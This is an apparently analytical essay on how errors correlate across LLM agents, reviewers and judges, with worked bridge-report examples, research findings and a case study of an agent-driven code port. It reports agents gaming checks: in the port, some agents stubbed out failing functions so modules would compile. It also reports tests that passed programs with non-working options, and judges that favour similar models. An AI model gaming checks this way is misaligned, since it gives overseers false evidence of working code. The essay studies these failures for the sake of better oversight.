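An independent reviewer that catches 80% of errors reduces a 5% error rate to 1%, if the system then corrects everything it catches. If the reviewer cannot detect 40% of the errors, 2 percentage points remain. It also misses a fifth of the other 3 points, or 0.6, which leaves an error rate of 2.6%. A second reviewer with the same blind spot reduces this to 2.1%, and adding more cannot reduce it below 2%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives such a limit for chains of reviewers that share blind spots with the model whose work they check.

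### The effective number of voters

A common summary of shared error is the number of independent voters that would give as steady an average as the actual panel. Record 1 when a voter is wrong and 0 when it is right. If each voter's record has variance v and each pair has correlation r, the average of n voters has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of n_eff independent voters has variance v/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

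n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Voters, n | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that the voters have similar error rates and that all pairs are about equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when error variances differ, the formula describes an average of standardised errors rather than the raw votes. The effective number also doesn't directly measure how often the majority is right, since a panel of poor voters can have a high effective number.

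*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. A method that does not assume equal correlations gave the same result.

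The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the vote was right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of such gaps, except for one unstable method that closed more of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of those items. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

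Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. It was 2.0 in a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Other panels give similar results:

| Panel | Voters | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
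| Labels for products in online shops | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Judgements of which response is better | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The second row comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), where the 21 voters were combinations of models and prompts. The panel outperformed each of its members, so voting can help even when the effective number is low. The third row comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which also shows how correlation can mislead a developer comparing two systems. If ten judges each assess 100 pairs of responses, treating their 1,000 votes as independent makes the result look too certain. Doing so produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of trial samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

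### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, a vote can still succeed if their answers differ and a third model is right. If they give the same wrong answer, they can outvote the third model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often each pair of models gave the same answer on the questions both got wrong.

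On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Random picking is a low baseline, because even independent models would match more often than that when one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

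Models from the same developer agreed 2.2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the second, after controlling for the other measured characteristics. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on the second leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where the fitted equation predicts that two models of average accuracy agree about 60% of the time, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree about 74% of the time.

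More accurate models make fewer errors, so this does not mean that they fail together more often in total. Their remaining errors may be on misleading questions. Some may also be correct answers marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken, and accurate models would naturally agree on those.

Models from different companies are not necessarily different. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

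*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how such similarity affects judges. Its similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, described earlier, but corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. The measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models that divide their probability between the same options count as similar even if their final choices differ.

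Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version with known answers.

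A judge may accept an error because it would make the same mistake, rather than because it favours its own model family. Either way, a reviewer from the writer's model family is more likely to accept the writer's errors.

### Copies, mixtures and hard questions

Beaumaster and Schrater tried to separate errors caused by the base model from errors caused by hard questions. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In their version, each player followed one of two hidden conventions about what a hint means. Four Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini read the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. The researchers counted how often three observers of the same player were all wrong. The table covers players who had received a hint, since that was the only evidence about their convention.

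| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Mixture of three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini | 20.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its three copies failed together more than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini's did. When one Opus copy misread a player who had received a hint, the other three samples did too 78% of the time. At its highest effort setting, Opus used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate on these players, and its errors overlapped by almost the same amount.

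Over all players, the Claude copies failed together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A statistical model based only on each model's accuracy and how hard each player was to read gave 3.8 to 11.2 times, so shared difficulty explains most of the overlap. The remaining excess, which is specific to the base model, was absent for Haiku and largest for Opus, whose copies failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted. Teams that mixed models showed no such excess, but their members still failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

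Kohli seems to disagree, attributing only 6.8% of the gap between the actual and the predicted vote to shared difficulty. But Kohli measures difficulty by disagreement among people, while Beaumaster and Schrater infer it from the models' own errors. A question can be easy for people and hard for every model, so how simple a task seems to a person is a poor predictor of how much agents' errors will overlap.

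A prompt can also cause shared errors. In the game, most samples for players who had received no hint chose the convention that the prompt listed first. A developer can remove this bias by varying the order. When half of each team's copies received the two conventions with their labels swapped, the common default disappeared, but the teams still did worse than teams with independent errors.

### Chains and debates

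Agents can also come to share errors by communicating. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how small models from four families answered questions separately and after exchanging messages, then estimated how different features changed the correlation between two agents' successes and failures.

| Feature of the pair | Change in correlation |
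|---|---|
| No communication, different families and roles | 0.35 (starting level) |
| In a chain | +0.18 |
| In a debate | +0.12 |
| In a tree | +0.07 |
| Around a central agent | +0.01 |
| Same model family | +0.10 |
| Same role in the prompt | +0.01 |

By this estimate, two agents from the same model family in a chain have a correlation of about 0.64. The estimate for model family is less certain than the one for chains, because removing model family from the regression barely changed the fit. Roles had a tiny effect, which suggests that telling one copy of a model to be a critic and another to be an analyst does little to make their errors less alike.

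Correlation also rises when agents correct each other and all end up right, so a higher correlation is not always harmful. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, a chain corrected 55% of wrong answers and made 6% of right answers wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it corrected only 9% of wrong answers and made 32% of right answers wrong. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA still rose slightly because most answers were initially wrong. But agreement after the exchange was weaker evidence of correctness, since some agents had adopted another's mistake.

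Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, found a clearer loss when models shared their reasoning. Three models from different developers used the same search results to judge whether 1,189 events had happened. Their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best model alone. When the models saw each other's reasoning and could change their answers, the majority was right 76.1% of the time. A developer who wants independent votes should therefore collect them before the agents see each other's reasoning.

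### Shared preferences and slant

Agents can also share preferences that don't produce an obvious mistake. For example, a reviewer that favors its own model's style may choose a fluent section over a more accurate one. This self-preference is hard to measure because the reviewer's model may have written the better text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score that a model gives its own answer.

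*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own family's text with how often other judges prefer that text. The differences were small in this test. A Gemma judge preferred its own family's text 3.8 percentage points more often than the other judges did, and a Llama judge 2.6 points more often, while a Qwen judge preferred its own family's text 2.8 points less often.

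Labels that name an output's author can also bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections of story requirements, which carry no recognisable writing style. The models showed no self-preference when authorship was hidden. A selection's score rose when it was labelled as the judge's own and fell when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. A system should therefore hide authorship from its reviewers, which is easy to do, although style may still reveal the author of ordinary prose.

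Slant can also grow or shrink as agents pass a text along. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues studied this by having each model in a chain rephrase or continue the previous model's text. Properties such as positivity and toxicity tended to drift towards a typical level. The drift was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended.

Suppose a model's typical positivity is 6 on a ten-point scale, and each agent closes half of the gap between the text it receives and that level. A text that starts at 2 moves to 4, 5 and 5.5, and one that starts at 10 moves to 8, 7 and 6.5. A warning about a corroded bridge could become milder in this way without any agent stating a false fact.

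Repeated summarising can also favour social stereotypes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found in 2023 that an early version of ChatGPT, when repeatedly summarising stories, kept details that fitted gender stereotypes more often than details that did not. Newer models may behave differently. A developer can score the text for slant on the same scale after each agent's turn, and limit slant by giving later agents the original document as well as the latest draft.

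### Adding other model families

Using another developer's model usually reduces overlap, but the gain may be small. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Measured errors are therefore a better basis than brand for choosing a second model.

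The second model may also be less accurate. In the Hanabi experiment, using different Claude models instead of copies of Opus reduced joint failures from 9.0% to 7.5%, but raised the observers' average error rate from 11.5% to 17.4%. Adding the weaker GPT-5.4-mini raised the average to 20.4% and did not reduce joint failures further.

A calculation shows when a weaker model is worth adding to a vote. Suppose the strong model is wrong on 5% of figures, including 2% on which all its copies are wrong together. Assume also that the weaker models' errors are independent of the strong model's and of each other's, which favors the weaker models, and that all wrong votes on a figure go to the same answer.

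| Three voters | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Three copies of the strong model | 2.3% |
| Strong model and two different models, each wrong 10% of the time | 1.9% |
| Strong model and two different models, each wrong 15% of the time | 3.5% |
| Strong model and two different models, each wrong 20% of the time | 5.6% |

The different models do better than the copies only if they are wrong less than about 11% of the time. If they are wrong 20% of the time, the vote is less accurate than the strong model alone. Kohli found this on a second set of sentence pairs, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time and the nine-model panel was right 77.7% of the time.

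A weaker model can be more useful as a reviewer, because it does not have to produce the answer. The reviewer with a 40% blind spot catches 80% of the errors it can see, which is 48% of all errors. A different model that catches 60% of all errors would leave 2.0% of figures wrong instead of 2.6%. This advantage could disappear if the different model rejected many more correct figures.

### Adding other sources

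Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, varied the reviewers' model and data source separately. Agents proposed actions on simulated computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing access rights. Two calls to small reviewer models checked each proposal, which passed only if both approved it. The second call used either the same model as the first or a different one, and read data from either the same upstream system or an independent copy. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed.

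| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by about 11. When the shared data were out of date but the independent copy could still be current, two different models approved 82% of unsafe proposals when both used the shared data and 7% when one read the copy. When every source was out of date, different models with different sources still approved 41% of unsafe proposals.

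The second model's contribution may have had little to do with independence, because it rejected more proposals than the first. When reading the independent source, it rejected 63% of safe proposals, compared with 27% for the first model. Using both models with that source, instead of one, reduced unsafe actions from 14.7% to 10.1% of all proposals, but the share of tasks completed safely fell from 45.3% to 27.5%.

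The size of the source effect also depends on how often the shared data fail, and Zheng and colleagues deliberately made them fail in many scenarios. An independent source helps only if the reviewer can understand it. The effect did not appear in a second test, on questions about financial tables. One reviewer model rejected every answer, and the other approved 17% of wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one.

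Documents that look independent can have the same origin. For example, the county's website and the bridge owner's summary may both copy their figure from one old inspection. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) argues that no rule for combining agents' reports can tell corroboration from repetition using the reports alone. Five workers that each found a separate inspection giving 40 tonnes can return the same reports as five that all read the same inspection.

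Treating copied reports as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose an agent is 19 times as likely to report a limit of 40 tonnes when that is the true limit as when it is not. Five independent reports of 40 tonnes would multiply the odds that the limit is 40 by 19^5, or about 2.5 million, whereas five exact copies of one report would multiply them by only 19.

Deleting similar reports does not solve the problem. In Bara's experiments, the results of such a filter depended strongly on how the reports were presented and barely on whether they had the same origin. The system has to record where each figure came from, tracing copies back to the original measurement if it can. It should then count five reports from one inspection as one piece of evidence about the bridge, although several readings can still catch a worker's copying error.

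### Adding tools and people

A program that repeats a calculation does not share the model's arithmetic errors, but it cannot correct a misread number. Zheng and colleagues also tested exact checks by a database, which looked up the conditions and made the change in one indivisible step. When the checks covered all the conditions for a safe action, none of 216 runs ended in an unsafe action, and the system completed 81% of the tasks safely. When the checks left out conditions such as human approval, 13% of runs ended in an unsafe action. Such a check is easy to write for whether a bridge's load exceeds its design limit, but not for whether an inspector's note describes serious damage.

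People make different errors from models, but they also share errors with one another. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed three datasets of human judgements. In one, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and in the other two, 2.7 times as often. Kohli estimates that panels of people contained about twice as many effective voters as the model panel. That comparison is biased in favour of people, because the majority of the same group of people determined which answers counted as correct.

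Exchanging information can make people's errors more alike. Pairs of forecasters who worked in the same team and saw each other's predictions were wrong together roughly 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training showed no such increase. A person who reviews a bridge figure should therefore read the inspection record and write down an answer before seeing the agents' conclusions.

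Agreement among agents can help decide which cases need human review. In Kota's test, the system could automatically settle the 47% of questions on which the models agreed with high confidence, and it was right on 97.9% of those. But if people review only the disputed cases, they never see the errors on which the agents agree. In Kohli's main test, checking all 681 disputed items would have missed 29 of the panel's 280 errors. Checking a small random sample of the unanimous answers would let a developer estimate how common such errors are.

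Zheng and colleagues counted every decision passed to a person as safe, so their results do not show how well people handle these cases. The experiments on human checking described earlier suggest that a real reviewer would miss some errors.

### Measuring overlap on a labelled sample

To measure how much the agents' errors overlap, a developer needs outputs with known answers, preferably from the kind of task the system will do. Those answers should come from evidence that the agents will not use. If the answer key and the agents both rely on the same outdated record, for example, the agents' shared error will look correct. Each agent then answers separately, and the developer records which answers are wrong.

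Suppose two workers each find the load limits of 400 bridges:

| | Worker B right | Worker B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A right | 366 | 14 |
| Worker A wrong | 10 | 10 |

Worker A is wrong on 5% of the figures and Worker B on 6%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.2 figures, but here it is 10. The correlation is

r = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)),

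where p_A and p_B are the two error rates and p_AB is the share of figures that both got wrong. In this example r is 0.43. With more than two agents, the developer averages r over all pairs and puts the average into the formula for n_eff. It is also worth counting how many of the ten joint errors are the same wrong number, since those are the errors most likely to win a vote.

The sample must contain enough errors, so a lower error rate requires more items. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but those models were wrong about a third of the time, so 200 items contained about 65 errors per model. At a 5% error rate, finding 65 errors would take about 1,300 bridge figures. In the table above, Worker B is also wrong on half of the 20 items that Worker A got wrong, but with so few errors the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

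To find out why the agents' errors overlap, the developer can change one thing at a time. Running the same model on another source shows how much overlap comes from the source, and running another model on the same source shows how much comes from the model. Overlap that remains after both changes probably comes from hard questions or an unnoticed common origin. Repeating the test after the agents exchange messages shows how much overlap communication adds.

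Developers should test reviewers slightly differently, using wrong outputs that the system's own workers produced. A reviewer may catch 80% of errors that a developer planted but only 48% of those its own base model made, as in the example with the 40% blind spot. Developers can detect this gap by comparing how often the reviewer accepts wrong outputs from its own base model and from another model, provided the two sets of errors are about equally hard to spot. They should repeat these tests after changing a base model, because a more accurate model may leave fewer errors that its copies can catch.

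## Checking the assembled result

A report can be wrong even when every section is correct on its own. In the report on twenty bridges, this can happen in at least four ways.

The plan can leave out a subtask. Suppose a report needs one section on each of a county's twenty bridges, and one bridge appears in the county's records under two names. The orchestrator lists that bridge twice and overlooks another. Twenty workers then write twenty accurate sections, so counting the sections doesn't show that a bridge is missing.

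Two workers can use different definitions. For example, an engineer may give a bridge one weight limit for everyday traffic and another for occasional heavy loads. One worker reports the everyday limit of bridge 4, which is 36 tonnes, and another reports the heavy-load limit of bridge 5, which is 40 tonnes. Both figures are correct, but bridge 5 has an everyday limit of only 30 tonnes, so the summary is wrong to rank it as stronger.

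The assembling agent can drop a qualification. For example, a section might give a bridge's limit as 40 tonnes if lorries cross one at a time, but the summary table has a column only for the weight. Someone who reads only the table might let two 30-tonne lorries cross together.

The orchestrator can also divide up the wrong question. Suppose the county wants to know whether a 38-tonne crane can get from its depot to the port. The agents could report twenty load limits correctly and still miss a low railway arch that blocks the route.

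A reviewer who sees one section at a time cannot catch any of these errors. Subtasks that each look harmless can also combine into a harmful task, so a check for misuse has to cover the full request as well as each subtask.

### How well models combine results

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, such as downloading the right versions of files, diagnosing computer faults and writing survey articles. The orchestrator had to divide the task, pick workers from a pool of six cheaper models, give them subtasks and combine what they returned. It could not use tools or do the work itself.

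A language model then read the records of the runs and scored the orchestrator from 0 to 100 on three skills. For decomposition, it judged whether the subtasks matched the structure of the task without repeating each other. For delegation, it judged whether each worker had a specific role, a suitable model and a concrete assignment. For assembly, it judged whether the orchestrator compared the workers' results and used their evidence to settle disagreements. Its instructions were to score the orchestrator's conduct, not the correctness of the final answer.

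Assembly scored consistently lower than decomposition and delegation. The drop was largest on survey articles and on tables compiled from web searches, and the weaker models had the most trouble. Gao and colleagues conclude that current models are better at assigning subtasks than at integrating the results.

That conclusion depends on the model that did the scoring. To check the model's scores, a person scored 50 runs of each kind of task. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.79 for decomposition, 0.77 for delegation and 0.73 for assembly. The person and the model therefore ranked the runs similarly on each skill, but 60 points for assembly may not mean the same as 60 points for delegation. If the model had taken 15 points off every assembly score, the correlations would be the same and assembly would still look like the weakest skill. The model could also see delegation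 directly in the messages to workers, but had to infer assembly from what the orchestrator did next.

The benchmark offers some support for splitting large writing tasks. On survey articles, a team with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator scored 40.5 out of 100. A single Haiku agent scored 26.2, or 31.3 when it could keep revising until it had cost as much as the team. The team also did better on long collections of documents and on web tables, but not on fault diagnosis. Some of its advantage may come from the other models in the worker pool, which the single agent could not use.

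Written advice often improved the finished results. Gao and colleagues had a model extract lessons from GPT-5.4's earlier runs and gave them to other orchestrators, including Haiku. On survey articles, lessons from all four kinds of task raised Haiku's score, from 40.5 to between 41.3 and 51.4. On web tables, only lessons from the same kind of task helped, raising its score from 19.1 to 23.6, while lessons from reading long documents lowered it to 11.4. The lessons came from runs on the benchmark itself, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. Lessons from the same kind of task worked best in both cases, so a developer of bridge reports should write instructions for those reports and not rely only on general advice about teamwork.

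### Arguments with no visible flaw

Checking each part separately can miss an error when the parts form an argument. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), in their work on debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A debater defending a wrong answer can build a long argument whose steps all look sound. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

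For example, a quick test can prove that a large number is not prime without finding its divisors. Suppose somebody argues that such a number is prime by splitting the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claiming of each range that it contains no divisor. If only one range contains a divisor, 999 of the 1,000 claims are true. A checker who doesn't know which range that is could reasonably call each claim 99.9% likely to be true, even though the test has proved the conclusion false.

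Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since published two replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) deals with questions that a person could in principle answer by following a long, explicit procedure. It proves that an honest debater can win on such questions with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more, while the judge checks only a few steps. The proof does not help with questions for which nobody can write the procedure down.

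In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one system breaks a claim into subclaims, and its opponent estimates how likely each one is to be true. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, the first system has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. The proof requires that the conclusion not depend on very small changes in the estimates. The argument about 1,000 ranges fails this condition because changing each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point can decide the outcome.

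Both replies are mathematical results about idealised debaters, and ordinary agent systems have no such opponent. But the condition in the second reply is useful to anyone who checks a result part by part. Suppose the crane's route crosses all twenty bridges, and a reviewer is 99% sure of each load limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty limits are right is 82%. This hardly matters if every bridge can carry 60 tonnes, since a 38-tonne crane could still cross despite a small error. But if several limits are 39 tonnes, the conclusion depends on small details in many sections, and approving the sections one by one gives little assurance.

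An agent can produce an argument with hidden flaws without intending to deceive anyone. If a system keeps revising a text until a reviewer accepts it, the remaining flaws tend to be ones the reviewer cannot see. The best protection is a direct test of the conclusion, like the quick test for primes, because it can show that there is an error even when nobody has located it.

### Checking the plan before work starts

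A reviewer can check that the plan has a subtask to meet every requirement in the original request, and that every subtask serves a requirement. For the bridge report, a program can also match the plan against the county's register of bridges by identification number instead of name, which would catch the bridge listed twice.

The developer can check whether the subtasks will answer the question by inventing a result for each one and trying to write the conclusion. This takes a few minutes and needs no agents. For example, someone using twenty made-up load limits to decide whether a crane can reach the port will soon notice that they also need the crane's height.

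In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes in detail planning on a much larger scale. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes the model he used, so he is not a neutral source.

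Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions into a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of data and recorded this in a second file. Reviewing agents looked for conflicts between the two documents, and Sumner read both. The documents settled choices that separate workers might otherwise have made differently.

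Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files, but this trial did not expose every problem. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to set aside or discard each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible and later split the agents among four separate copies.

### Testing the joins

Twenty sections form 190 pairs, which is too many to compare one by one. It takes less work to compare each section with a single list of definitions, which needs only twenty comparisons, and then check the facts that appear in more than one place. A program can confirm that every limit in the summary matches its section and uses the same kind of rating. If workers record conditions in a separate field, the program can also confirm that each condition appears beside its number. Contradictions in prose are harder to find, but a model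 can collect every statement about a particular road, for example, and put them side by side so that a reader can see whether two sections give different traffic counts.

Sumner divided the port differently at each stage, as the pieces came together:

| Stage | Piece given to each group of agents | What tested it, besides the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | One file | Nothing yet |
| Compilation | One of about 100 modules, with its errors | The Rust compiler |
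| First runs | One Bun command that crashed | Running the command |
| Repairs | One failing test file | Bun's existing tests |

Each group had one agent that wrote the code, two that reviewed it and one that applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to look for reasons it would fail. Sumner ran about 50 such workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once.

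Every file had gone through two reviews and a round of corrections before anyone tried to compile the code. Once the agents had resolved circular dependencies between modules, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner had expected the new code not to work at first because he had barred the agents from running the compiler while they wrote. But the number of errors shows that reviewing files separately does little to establish whether they fit together.

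A compiler strictly checks whether modules fit together, but not whether they do what they are supposed to do. When Sumner asked the agents to get every module to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. This followed the wording of the subtask but not his intent. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

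### Testing the whole against an outside standard

Sumner judged the finished port by Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript and test Bun's behaviour from outside, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite contains 60,624 tests and makes almost 1.4 million checks. After 11 days, the port passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test, and he checked that the tests were actually running.

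As the only engineer supervising the agents, he read their output and changed the instructions when he found a recurring mistake, instead of correcting the code by hand. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year for the same work. Nobody gave the port to a single agent for comparison, so the result is not evidence that splitting the work produced better code, though running 64 agents at once must have saved time.

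By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 defects that the port had introduced. Most involved code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which a reviewer comparing the two versions could easily miss:

- A line that registered a file for automatic reloading sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs the contents of such a check in every version of the program, but Rust removed them from the version that users receive. The feature worked for developers and failed for users.
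- An agent entered 64 as a temporary value for a storage setting, with a note that a later phase would supply the real one. The original value was up to 2,048. The change cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that.
- Bun interpreted colour codes in text after inserting package names instead of before. A package called "oxfmt" appeared on screen as "oxfmtr".

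The temporary setting is an assembly error, because one agent left work for another and nobody did it. Searching for notes about unfinished work before release might have caught it. The debugging check shows why the final test has to run on the exact version users will get.

Nineteen defects is a minimum, because it includes only those known by July. The Rust version became the stable release on 20 August (Bun, 2026). The agents could see the tests and kept changing the code until it passed, so passing is weaker evidence than passing tests they had never seen.

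Outside use provides some of that missing evidence. Prisma, which runs a cloud service on Bun, found that the port behaved better than the previous stable release under Prisma's conditions. It also warned that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the parts that bypass Rust's memory checks. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a Bun version number that supported Sumner's claim that the product already used the port.

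Most projects do not start with a million checks, so agents have to write the tests as well as the program. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) shows how misleading such tests can be. In the study, agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities from the manuals. Some agents first turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests. Other agents then designed the program, wrote it one checklist item at a time, and audited the result.

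One of the utilities was make, which builds other programs from their source code. The agents' version passed all the tests they had written for it and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers then tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages with it. These attempts exposed missing and incomplete features that took about another week to fix.

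In the agents' version of `less`, a program for reading text one screen at a time, 11 options did nothing. This went undetected through four audits, while 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The agents had derived both the program and its tests from the same manual, and some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The plan correctly stated that several options needed a scrolling mechanism, but no agent built it. A developer should therefore compare the finished work with the plan, as well as the plan with the request. To test an option, they should run the program with and without it and confirm that the results differ.

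Tests that the agents didn't write can also have gaps. The agents' version of grep, a text-search program, lacked an option described in grep's manual. Neither four audits, nor the agents' tests, nor the original program's tests revealed the omission.

As a last check, Shafique and colleagues fuzzed the finished programs, feeding them large amounts of random or altered input and watching for crashes and hangs. They had forbidden the agents to use fuzzing during development, so the agents could not prepare for it. Fuzzing exposed 5 distinct failures in the agent-written programs and 19 in the established human-written versions. Three of the five came from older code libraries that both versions used.

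The fuzzing results are strong evidence that the agents' programs withstand bad input, but not that they do everything in the manual. An option that does nothing will not crash, so fuzzing could not have found the 11 such options in `less`. The agents' version of `make` also had no fuzzing failures, and only building real software with it showed how much was missing.

For the bridge report, last year's route permits could serve the same purpose as the Linux kernel. Before the workers start, a county engineer picks ten past requests, such as moving a particular crane to the port, and hides them and the correct decisions from the agents. Someone who hasn't seen the plan then decides each request using only the finished report. A bridge missing from the report, a lost condition or an unanswered question about height could cause a wrong decision or make a decision impossible. Ten correct decisions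 would be encouraging, but the report could still lead to the wrong decision on as many as one request in four.

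## Keeping records and tracing a wrong result to its source

Suppose the county finds that its finished report gives bridge 7 a limit of 44 tonnes, although the bridge can carry only 34. Running the agents again may not reproduce the mistake, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The engineer investigating the error therefore depends on the records saved during the original run.

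### What to keep

| What to save | What the engineer can find out about bridge 7 |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent received, including its instructions | Whether the worker knew which kind of limit to report |
| Each output, exactly as the agent returned it | Whether the 44 came from the worker or from the assembly |
| The model version and its settings | Whether the errors began after a model update |
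| What each tool returned, as well as the request | Whether the search found the newest inspection |
| The version of every document an agent read | Whether the worker had an outdated record |
| Who accepted the output, and on what grounds | Whether anyone reviewed the figure |
| Crashes, retries and any text the surrounding software added | Whether an agent wrote the number at all |

Many logs leave out the agents' inputs and contain only what the agents wrote. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses such logs. The engineer can see from one that a worker wrote 44, but not whether it received the page with the figure 34. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs with more complete records. According to *ReCast* (2026), these include the input, output and tool exchanges for every action,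 along with the task instructions and the configuration of the agents.

The engineer needs a saved copy of each document the worker read, because somebody may replace the linked page after the run. A hash of the text would reveal the change, but the engineer couldn't recover the original text from it.

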